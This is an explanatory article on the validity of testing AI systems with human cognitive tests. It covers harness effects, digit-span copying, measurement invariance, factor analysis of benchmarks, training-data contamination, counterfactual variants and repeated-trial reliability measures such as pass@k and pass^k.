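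They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence will depend on the harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that tools can change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory.

Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Someone choosing a product should test it with everything that comes with it. Someone making a claim about a particular ability should exclude any aid that substitutes for that ability, such as search in a test of factual memory, but can allow other aids, such as notes in a test of reasoning.

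The source of the help also matters. The provider adapter returns only information based on the model's own earlier work and on what happened in the game. Schema adds a method that people devised, and a harness tuned to particular games adds people's knowledge of those games. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, makes roughly this distinction. In a response quoted by The Decoder, he accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark.

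The boundary between a model's own abilities and outside workarounds will keep changing. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and later became part of the models, and the technical report predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would also be built into models. A technique recorded as a workaround in one year's profile may therefore be part of the model by the next year.

### Telling a blocked ability from a missing one

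One way to check is to present the same problem in different formats, as Galatzer-Levy and colleagues did with algebra in words and in pictures. A tester could do this with the everyday scenes that GPT-6 Astra misread, for example by describing the shelf of law journals in words, including the width of each gap and of the two extra books. A correct answer would suggest that the model had trouble seeing the gaps, while answering again that the books would not fit would suggest trouble reasoning about space. Several formats are better than two, because two can share the same obstacle.

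Testers should also give people and models equal help, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, though this sometimes means treating them differently. In ARC-AGI-3, people see a coloured picture, while models receive the grid as text. This follows Firestone's suggestion to give each a suitable version, but it also means that a perfect score is not evidence that a model can see. Testers should take the same care with memory, as with the game history in the box test.

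Finally, testers can examine each part of a task separately. Winning an ARC-AGI-3 game requires exploring, working out the rules, identifying the goal and planning a route to it. If a model wins once it knows the rules, its planning works and the problem is in an earlier step. Knowing the rules makes a game easier for anyone, so the tester also needs to know how much the same hint helps people. A model can also have trouble only at the last step. On ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles, models sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid.

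The record of a failed attempt can also help locate the fault. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. This comparison can show where an attempt went wrong, but it cannot show by itself whether the model or the harness caused the error. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, the model seemed confused and slow to progress, and only the rerun with its reasoning retained showed how much of the confusion came from the harness.

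## Does a test made for people measure the same thing in an AI system?

Even under fair testing conditions, with clear instructions, enough time and all its notes, an AI system can earn its score through a different ability from the one the test measures in people. The digit-span test is a simple example.

### Remembering digits and copying them

In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a series of digits, about one per second, and the person repeats them in the same order or backwards. The person hears each digit only once, so they have to hold the series in mind. Most adults can repeat about seven digits. A language model usually receives the digits as text in its prompt, where they stay while it writes its answer, so it can repeat them in order just by copying.

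In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave written versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with downloadable weights and compared the results with published data on people. The table shows how often each group got a whole series of digits right.

| Digit-span task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nine digits, same order | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Three digits, backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |

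Some of the models must have been better at repeating nine digits than at reversing three. Memory capacity cannot explain this, because anyone who can hold nine digits can hold three. The results make more sense if the forward task measures copying text and the backward task measures reordering it. Hou and colleagues say that the scores do not estimate capacity, because the digits stayed visible.

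A word-learning task had the same problem. People hear a list of 16 words five times and recall as many as they can after each reading. They recalled 7.2 words on average after the first reading and about 1.5 more after each later reading. The models, which could still see the list, produced 13.5 words the first time and did not improve. People's rising scores show that they were learning the list, but the models' flat scores show only that they could read it.

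The strongest models do well at repeating digits both forwards and backwards. This makes their scores harder to interpret, because either copying or remembering the digits would produce a perfect result. The very high working-memory scores on the Wechsler scale are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Deleting the digits from the prompt before asking for them would not fix the digit span test. A model with fixed weights and no notes would score zero because its design leaves it no other record of the digits. The test works for people because their memory of the digits is partial and fades within seconds, whereas a standard model has either the full text or none of it.

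### What equal scores require

Psychologists face a milder form of this problem whenever they give one test to two groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of a language. A mathematics question with a long story may be harder for the non-native speakers even if they are equally good at mathematics. To compare the groups fairly, psychologists need measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

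P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation allows one group to score higher on average, as long as the whole difference comes from ability.

Suppose a test has ten forward and ten backward digit items, and its designers want to measure the ability to hold and rearrange digits. The numbers below are invented.

| Test-taker | Chance on each forward item | Chance on each backward item | Expected total out of 20 |
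|---|---|---|---|
| Person with moderate ability | 70% | 50% | 12 |
| Person with low ability | 40% | 20% | 6 |
| Model with low ability | 100% | 20% | 12 |

The model has the same expected total as the person with moderate ability, but the same ability as the person who would score 6. The other six points come from copying. Invariance fails on the forward items, where a person with low ability has a 40% chance of success and a model with the same ability has a 100% chance.

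The example takes for granted that the backward items work the same way for both groups. Researchers cannot avoid some assumption of this kind, as a common statistical model of test answers shows:

xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on item i, ξ is the test-taker's ability, and αᵢ is the score expected when ξ is zero. The loading λᵢ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and εᵢ is random error. Researchers estimate these numbers separately for each group and compare them. If only the loadings match, they call the result metric invariance. Comparing average scores also requires equal values of αᵢ.

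Suppose that something other than ability helps models on every item, raising each αᵢ by λᵢ × c for some constant c. The expected score becomes αᵢ + λᵢ(ξ + c), the same as for a group with c more units of ability, so no analysis of the answers could distinguish the two cases. Statistical checks can find items that favour one group more than other items do, but not an advantage spread evenly across the whole test.

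### Equal totals in a chemistry class

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues ran this kind of check on a 22-question multiple-choice chemistry test in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. An item shows differential functioning if test-takers from two groups who do equally well on the rest of the test have different chances of getting it right. The researchers had answers from 931 high-school students and gave the test 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

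Students averaged 71% across the questions and chatbots 76%, but the gaps on individual questions were much larger. Chatbots got 92% on question 16 and students 43%, while on question 6 students got 92% and chatbots 48%. After discarding an unreliable item, the researchers asked two chemistry experts to explain the remaining differences. The chatbots had an advantage in following a concentration through several dilutions and in assigning oxidation states. Students had an advantage with diagrams that left out the solvent molecules, and with wording such as "were measured under the same conditions", which, when said of gas volumes, implies that a simple proportion will work.

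To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. Their preferred method rarely flagged an item on the chemistry test, apart from a few poor questions, and flagged none on a 40-question university entrance exam. With the real chatbots, it flagged 10 of the 40 exam questions.

Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students, so the 120 sets of answers contain far less information than 120 independent sets would. The false-alarm check could not reveal this problem because its student groups contained no such near-copies. The largest differences, at more than 40 percentage points, are hard to dismiss, but they describe these six chatbots and may not hold for others.

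### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues turn these concerns into a general argument in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026, first released in July 2025). They note that every human test depends on a sample of people, which psychologists use to check that each item tracks the trait and to revise items that do not. A score therefore has an established meaning only for the population that the sample represents. The SAT, for example, was designed for older adolescents, and nobody would use it to assess young children.

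An AI system is further outside the population than a young child is, so the test items may not relate to the trait as they did in the sample. The trait itself may not apply to an AI system either, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives. The test will still produce a score. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should not interpret that score as a human trait until they have tested for measurement invariance, and that researchers should develop tests for AI systems.

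A human-looking score on a personality questionnaire is weak evidence that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. These questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count towards extraversion. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to 3 if there are equally many of each. The human averages in one reference sample were between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that ignored the questions could look like a typical person.

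A test made for people can measure something different in a language model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models and compared the results with those from large samples of people. According to a summary in *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's. Checks of a questionnaire's internal consistency can miss this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, yet the usual consistency statistic could still look acceptable.

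The argument is weaker for ability tests because they have right answers. A model that picks option B every time will fail a mathematics exam. Ability tests can have their own shortcuts, as digit span does, but researchers have to find them test by test. Evidence about personality questionnaires does not establish that an ability test has one.

Social scientists also disagree about how strictly to require invariance across groups of people. *GYROval* gives the example of an index of emancipative values that researchers use to compare countries even though it fails strict invariance between them. Its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects the strict requirement, while Bart Meuleman and colleagues have shown that ignoring violations can distort conclusions. A failed invariance test does not make every comparison worthless, because the distortion may be small relative to the difference someone wants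 to interpret.

### Reddy's paradox

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, appears to offer striking evidence against using human tests on AI systems. The paper reports testing nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in four areas of CHC theory: reasoning, acquired knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. Reddy scored every answer both by exact matching, which gave a point only if the answer was identical to the expected one, and by having a second language model judge whether the answer contained the right idea.

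Every model scored 100% on the knowledge questions when graded by exact matching, but only 25% to 62% when graded by the judge. Reddy says this would be statistically impossible if the measurement were valid, and concludes that human cognitive frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

A scoring fault is a much better explanation. An answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea, so the exact-match score should never be higher than a competent judge's score. Reddy blames the models' wordiness, but wordy answers would lower the exact-match score. In the paper's example, a long answer to a question about the capital of France gets 0 by exact matching and 1 from the judge. Scores in the other three areas follow that pattern. In mathematics, for instance, GPT-5 got 28% by exact matching and 97% from the judge. The exact-match score is higher than the judge's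 only in knowledge, most likely because the program marked every knowledge answer as correct.

As printed, the judge's instructions are also faulty because they assign 1.0 to both correct and incorrect answers, though this may be a misprint. Reddy reports a correlation of only 0.175 between the two scoring methods, but this figure includes the knowledge questions, where one of the scores never varies. In the other areas, the correlations are between 0.33 and 0.69.

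The IQ scores are no more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121.4 by one method and 80.7 by another. Claude 3 Opus has an IQ of 85 by both, although the judge scored it above Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four areas. The first method therefore gives the weaker performer an IQ 36 points higher, which cannot be a sensible summary of these answers. The number of models is also uncertain, since the list of nine includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice and the results cover eight.

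Reddy's conclusion might still be true, but this study does not support it, because scoring people's results on a human test this way would also have produced a paradox.

### Using a score as a description

Supporters of human tests can reply that they need not claim anything about how a system works. If a model repeats nine digits correctly in 75% of trials, it does so whether or not it has anything like human memory. The principle behind this reply, given in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, is that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test alone. A digit-span result can be good evidence that a model copies short sequences accurately but poor evidence that it has a large working memory.

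Sühr and colleagues partly agree, saying that comparing models with people on human tests can offer valuable insights. Invariance also does not require identical mechanisms. A person and a model could do arithmetic by quite different internal steps and still satisfy the equation, provided that, if they were equally able, they had the same chance of answering each item correctly.

People who read an AI system's digit-span score usually want to predict how the system will do on something else, such as keeping track of figures in a long meeting. The evidence that digit span predicts other performance comes from people, so using it to make predictions about AI systems requires new evidence. Researchers could get that evidence without testing people, by giving digit span and the meeting task to many models and checking whether the models that do better on one also do better on the other.

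It may be accurate to say that a model scored higher than 98% of adults on a memory test. Concluding that the model has a better memory than 98% of adults also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same ability in the same way in the model and in people. Naming the columns of a profile after tasks instead of abilities would often be more accurate.

### How factor analysis groups tests

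The categories of a human ability profile would be easier to defend for AI systems if their abilities were organized like human ones. Psychologists call evidence of this organization internal structure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for using language models in psychology, gives an example from personality testing, where questions about extraversion should correlate more strongly with each other than with questions about neuroticism. Language models' answers to personality questions mostly don't reproduce the human pattern. For abilities, researchers usually look for structure with factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory.

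Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, then looks for a few unobserved dimensions, or factors, that would produce those correlations. Each test has a loading on each factor, which is a measure of how closely its scores follow that factor. If there is only one factor and all scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the real correlations are close to these values, one factor is enough to explain them.

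To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They shuffle each column of scores separately, which destroys any real connection between the tests, and keep only the factors that explain more of the variation than the corresponding factors in the shuffled data. They then name the factors by looking at which tests load on them, but the mathematics doesn't determine what a factor represents. A factor on which three mathematics tests load highly might reflect mathematical ability or practice with a certain question format.

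Haznitrama and colleagues analysed scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 language models on ten widely used AI benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. With one factor, the share of variance is the average squared loading, so a typical loading was about 0.87 and a typical correlation between two benchmarks was about 0.75. Correlations between human intelligence tests are commonly weaker, at around 0.5.

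Other collections of tests give more factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, studied 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a small number of factors captured most of the structure. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used 858 questions from six benchmarks, answered by 5,055 models. Its factors largely matched the benchmarks the questions came from. One consisted mainly of school mathematics problems from GSM8K, another of everyday procedures from HellaSwag, and a third of common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The paper treats these as skills, which is plausible, but all the questions in a benchmark also share a format and a set of authors. The number and meaning of the factors depend partly on which tests a study includes.

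### A general factor and uneven profiles

A strong general factor is compatible with uneven profiles, because the factor comes from correlations across models, while a profile compares a single model with people. The three imaginary models below illustrate this with standard scores based on human norms.

| Model | Mathematics | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 60 |
| B | 125 | 75 |
| C | 140 | 90 |

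The two tests correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the variation. Yet every model scores 50 points higher on mathematics than on everyday scenes, which gives each one a jaggedness index of 1.67. Factor analysis cannot detect this gap because calculating a correlation involves subtracting each test's average across the models, which removes any weakness they all share.

Real models share many weaknesses. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, showed similar visual deficits. A general factor therefore supports only predictions about how models compare with each other. If a new model is much better than other models at mathematics, it will probably also be better than them at many other things, but it may still be worse than a child at some of those things.

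### Separating ability from model size

A general factor can also arise from the choice of models. In a sample of children aged four to fourteen, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary and arithmetic, because all three increase with age. Model size could have the same effect as age, since language models with more parameters tend to do better on nearly every test. If model size correlates at 0.8 with each of two tests and nothing else connects them, the tests will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

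Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor models of AI benchmarks often end up measuring size in this way. Computer scientists have a different approach, which predicts benchmark results from size or from a few summary dimensions of other results, but Kearns objects that it leaves out measurement error and fits the particular benchmarks too closely. His structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In simplified form, it has two equations:

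capabilityₖ = aₖ + bₖ × log(size) + uₖ

scoreᵢ = cᵢ + λᵢ₁ × capability₁ + λᵢ₂ × capability₂ + … + eᵢ

Size affects the capabilities, which affect the scores. The term uₖ is the part of a capability that size does not predict, such as the benefit of better training data, and eᵢ is the measurement error in a benchmark. If other benchmarks measure the same capability, a benchmark that is contaminated or has many wrong answers in its key can therefore have a large error without greatly changing the estimate of that capability.

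Kearns fitted the model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for AI models with downloadable weights. The model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis once the comparison accounted for the complexity of each statistical model, and the dominant factor that seemed to represent the AI models' size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' approach.

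A general factor can be real even if model size explains it. If both reasoning and reading improve with size, a company choosing between a small and a large model should expect the large one to be better at both. But the factor then adds little information beyond the parameter count, and it gives no reason to think that improving a model's reasoning by other means would also improve its reading. Controlling for size is also hard with the leading commercial models, because their developers generally do not publish it.

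### Do human categories fit AI systems?

*CogBattery* directly tests human categories. Its 13 tasks fall into five groups, based on the area of psychology they come from: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for particular events or lists), social reasoning, and metacognition. It tests 54 models from 23 families, such as Qwen and Llama, with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters.

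Hou and colleagues used parallel analysis and found two shared dimensions. The larger one explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. When they removed the effect of size from every task, the largest remaining dimension still explained 27%, so size did not account for everything the scores had in common. The smaller of the original two dimensions was only slightly stronger than chance would produce, did not correspond to any obvious ability, and changed a good deal when the researchers resampled the model families.

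To test the five groups, the researchers left out one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each task. They first used only the main dimension, calculated from the other 12 tasks, and then added the family's results on the other tasks in the same group. If digit span belongs with the other working-memory tasks, adding the results on those tasks should improve the prediction of the digit-span score.

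The prediction error fell by 3%, with a 95% interval from a 6% increase to a 6% decrease. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes as the psychologists' categories, and about 15% of these groupings did at least as well as the categories themselves.

A null result like this can mean the test was too weak to detect anything. Hou and colleagues therefore simulated scores with groups about as distinct as those they found in a sample of 345 people. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of the random groupings matched the correct one. The test would probably have detected groups that distinct among the models too.

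The direct comparison with people is less conclusive. On average, correlations between tasks in the same group were 0.16 higher than correlations between tasks in different groups in the human sample, but 0.02 lower in the models. The uncertainty range for this difference between people and models included zero, partly because the human sample covered only five of the tasks. In one of them, n-back, the test-taker sees a series of letters and reports whether the current one matches the letter two or three places earlier. Scores on n-back correlated with scores on digit span, another working-memory task, at 0.32 among people and 0.08 among models.

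The written versions of the tasks may explain some of the mismatch. In people, both tasks require holding recent items in mind. For the models, the digits and letters stayed visible, so forward digit span became copying and n-back became finding the right place in a list. There is no particular reason to expect a model that is good at one to be good at the other. The failure of the human category may therefore reflect how the tests were adapted as much as how the models' abilities are organized.

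The models' errors on n-back also differed from people's. On ordinary letters that matched nothing relevant, the models reported a match 33% of the time and people 7%. A researcher could miss this difference by looking only at an effect the two groups shared, which was that both were more likely to report a false match when the same letter had appeared nearby but in the wrong position. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters still reported more false matches on ordinary letters than people did. By contrast, on the Stroop task, where the test-taker names a colour while ignoring a conflicting colour word, the gap between models and people was much smaller among these larger models.

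These results apply mainly to models that answer without writing out any reasoning, as 51 of the 54 did, and the sample included none of the leading commercial systems. No people took the written versions, so some differences between people and models may come from the change of format. A working-memory column in a profile of GPT-6 Astra could be more coherent than these results suggest, but the profile would need to include evidence of that.

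### Why 156 models are not 156 people

Factor analysis usually treats test-takers as independent. Many language models are less independent than two students who had the same teacher, because they are modified copies of other models. Developers release one model in several sizes, publish new versions every few months, and adapt each other's open models for special purposes.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the effect. When test-takers come in clusters of average size m, and scores within a cluster correlate at r, the effective number of independent test-takers for estimating an average is roughly

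effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 156 models came from 20 families of about eight, and scores within a family correlated at 0.8, the 156 models would provide about as much information about the average score as 24 independent models. The family sizes and the correlation are hypothetical, and estimating factors is different from estimating an average. But a sample of 24 would leave far more doubt about the number of factors than a sample of 156.

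Hou and colleagues deal with this by resampling and leaving out whole families, so that other models in the same family cannot help to predict a model's scores. This does not remove connections between families. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. If a widely used collection contains practice material for both mathematics and science exams, models trained on it will improve on both, and scores on the two tests will correlate even if the models use separate skills for them. Developers also tend to work on all the popular benchmarks at once, so newer models beat older ones on most of them. This is part of why a table that mixes models from several years will show a general factor. To find out whether two abilities depend on each other, researchers would need to change one through training and measure the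 effect on the other.

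## Does a high score survive new questions and repeated trials?

A model can score well without having the ability a test targets. The questions may have been in its training data, it may succeed only with one particular wording, or it may have been lucky on that run. Evaluators check for prior exposure first because there is little point in measuring how consistent a memorized answer is.

### Looking for the questions in the training data

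The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. A search for exact copies misses questions with small edits, so developers look for long runs of shared text. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI flagged test questions that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, then rescored the model without them. If the score falls sharply without the flagged questions, memorization probably raised the original score.

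Searching training data for text shared with a test misses questions that have been reworded or translated. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions. It matched GPT-4 on several benchmarks, and searches for shared text did not catch the reworded questions. A search can also raise false alarms, for example when a reading test quotes a public article but asks new questions about it. Outsiders usually cannot run the search, because most companies do not release their training data.

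### Comparing old questions with new ones

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but it could have read about those vulnerabilities in training. It scored 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

It is tempting to put the whole 61-point drop down to memory, but the recent vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs a reference group that has seen neither set of questions, such as human experts or an older model:

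excess drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (reference group's old score − reference group's new score)

If a model falls from 90% to 65% and experts fall from 80% to 70%, about 10 points of the model's drop reflect harder questions. The other 15 need another explanation, and the most obvious is exposure. Without a comparison with experts, the ExploitBench result shows only that 100% greatly overstated how Astra would do on new vulnerabilities, though for someone worried about new attacks, that matters more than the cause of the drop.

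In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school mathematics problems to match those in GSM8K in difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Contamination therefore varies a good deal between developers, and a public test can give a roughly correct score for one model and an inflated score for another.

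### Keeping the questions private

Questions don't stay new for long, so some evaluators use held-out tests, which they keep private. Running such a test can still expose its questions, because a company that offers its model only through its own servers receives every question an evaluator sends. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. In August 2026 Google DeepMind described a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations in cryptographically secure environments, which could address this problem (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Such a design aims to let a test run without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model's weights.

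Test makers can check for exposure by keeping some questions private. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam and kept 432 private. Models ranked almost the same on the public questions as on the full test, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If a later model does much better on the public questions than its private score would predict, the likely reason is that it had already been exposed to them.

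Even when test questions are kept completely secret, a model may piece together answers from similar questions and answers in its training data. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this process, which her colleague Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. For instance, a model that has read thousands of solved problems about two trains may solve a new one by putting new numbers into a familiar solution. Students do this too, and it works well for train problems, but it is misleading to treat the resulting score as evidence of a general ability to reason about speed and distance.

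The best protection against memorised answers is a task unlike anything in the training data. This is one reason GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is informative. ARC Prize observed the model turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track what was happening. Developers can practise on the public games, so the general format was not new to the model, but it still had to discover the rules of each private game.

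### Changing the alphabet

Evaluators who cannot invent a new kind of task can alter an existing one. Much of the early work with altered tasks used letter-string analogies, such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy tests they tried, including letter-string analogies. Such puzzles have been in print for decades, so critics suspected that GPT-3 had learned them from its training data.

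Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with counterfactual alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Some of their alphabets had letters in a different order, and others used symbols in place of letters. Here is an item of the first type, made up for illustration. In this alphabet, b and h have traded places:

a h c d e f g b i j k l …

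If "a h c d" changes to "a h c e", what does "e f g b" change to? The last letter moves one step forward, and i follows b in this reordered alphabet, so the answer is "e f g i". Someone who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "e f g c".

People did about as well on these items as on the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the set-up by asking them for the next or previous letter in the altered alphabet. The models were generally quite accurate, so they had not simply misunderstood the instructions.

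Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that models could solve the altered versions too. They argued that models had failed because the new items also require accurate counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which language models then did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting performed about as well as people. This suggests that poor counting kept the models from using an ability they had, but it also confirms that the unaided models could not be relied on to make the same analogy in a new alphabet.

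### Adding a fact that does not matter

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers, which barely affected the strongest models. Then they added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, five of which are rather small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 17.5 points.

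This widely discussed result is weaker evidence that language models do not reason than it looks, because the study did not compare them with people. People normally assume that every number in a school problem is there for a purpose. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers to get an age. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have learned the same habit from similar textbooks.

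Adding sentences to a problem can also make it incoherent. *DIMSUM* (2025) gives an example from an older test in which a story about money in the bank suddenly mentions a brother's shoe size. The researchers left that test out of their study for this reason.

### Is the new version just harder?

People need to take the altered questions too, because a model's score can fall when the questions are harder as well as when its ability is fragile. If people's scores fall as much as the model's, the alteration has probably made the questions harder for everyone. If only the model's score falls, the model was probably relying on something specific to the original version. *Response* (2023), an earlier study of GPT-3 with a synthetic alphabet, used human participants mainly to confirm that the altered problems were valid.

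If scores drop for the model but not for people, the cause may still be something other than a missing ability. The altered alphabet added counting to the analogy, and people may find counting easy. A missing ability becomes the best explanation once the model passes a comprehension check and still fails when given help with any extra skill the alteration requires. In *DIMSUM*, models that excelled on GSM8K did substantially worse on unfamiliar variants, but improved dramatically when they also received an outline of how the statements in each problem related to one another. They could do the arithmetic but had trouble working out what the text described.

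### Do current models still fail altered questions?

GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1-preview are no longer current models. In February 2025, *GSM-Infinite*, which generates arithmetic problems of any length and adds irrelevant quantities, found that odd values among the additions still confused some models. The best models of late 2026 handle simple rewording far better. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in Humanity's First Exam in families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the visual layout. They ran each question six times. In the mathematical and algorithmic families, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98.3% chance of getting four attempts at all four versions right.

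That score comes from a high reasoning setting, and the robustness can disappear when a model has little time to reason. The corresponding score for Gemini 4 Carbon was 97.5% at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. Models also still sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model gave the textbook solution to a famous riddle whose key condition they had altered, or accepted a false premise. This is the same kind of mistake as answering "e f g c", though it now accounts for under 1% of all answers on the test.

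### At least once, or every time?

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Two measures describe how much this matters. pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

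pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a system has a 97% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is above 99.999%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 88.5%. Pass@4 is relevant when something can reliably pick out the good answer, as a proof checker does in mathematics, while pass^4 matters when nobody checks the answers.

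Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. If a model gets c out of n runs right, and C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and set k at 4.

| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
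| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A single error in six runs lowers the pass^4 score by two-thirds but doesn't change the pass@4 score. Six correct runs are not strong evidence that a model can reliably answer a question, because a model with a true success rate of 61% would get all six right about one time in twenty. An evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts.

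The two measures also distinguish kinds of error that look the same in an average. Imagine two models that both score 97%. One has a 3% chance of failing each question, and the other always fails the same 3% of questions and never fails the rest. Their pass^4 scores are 88.5% and 97%. Running the first model several times and taking the most common answer would remove nearly all its errors, but this wouldn't help the second model.

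### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, from November 2026, applies this idea to elementary questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions, 316 of which include an image, form 136 families. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools.

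Their strictest measure, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family and averages the result over all families:

family pass^4 = pass^4(question 1) × pass^4(question 2) × pass^4(question 3) × pass^4(question 4)

It estimates the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The last column of the table gives the expected result if every attempt at every question were independent and equally likely to succeed.

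| Model | Single attempts | All 4 attempts at one question | All 16 in a family | All 16 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
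| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

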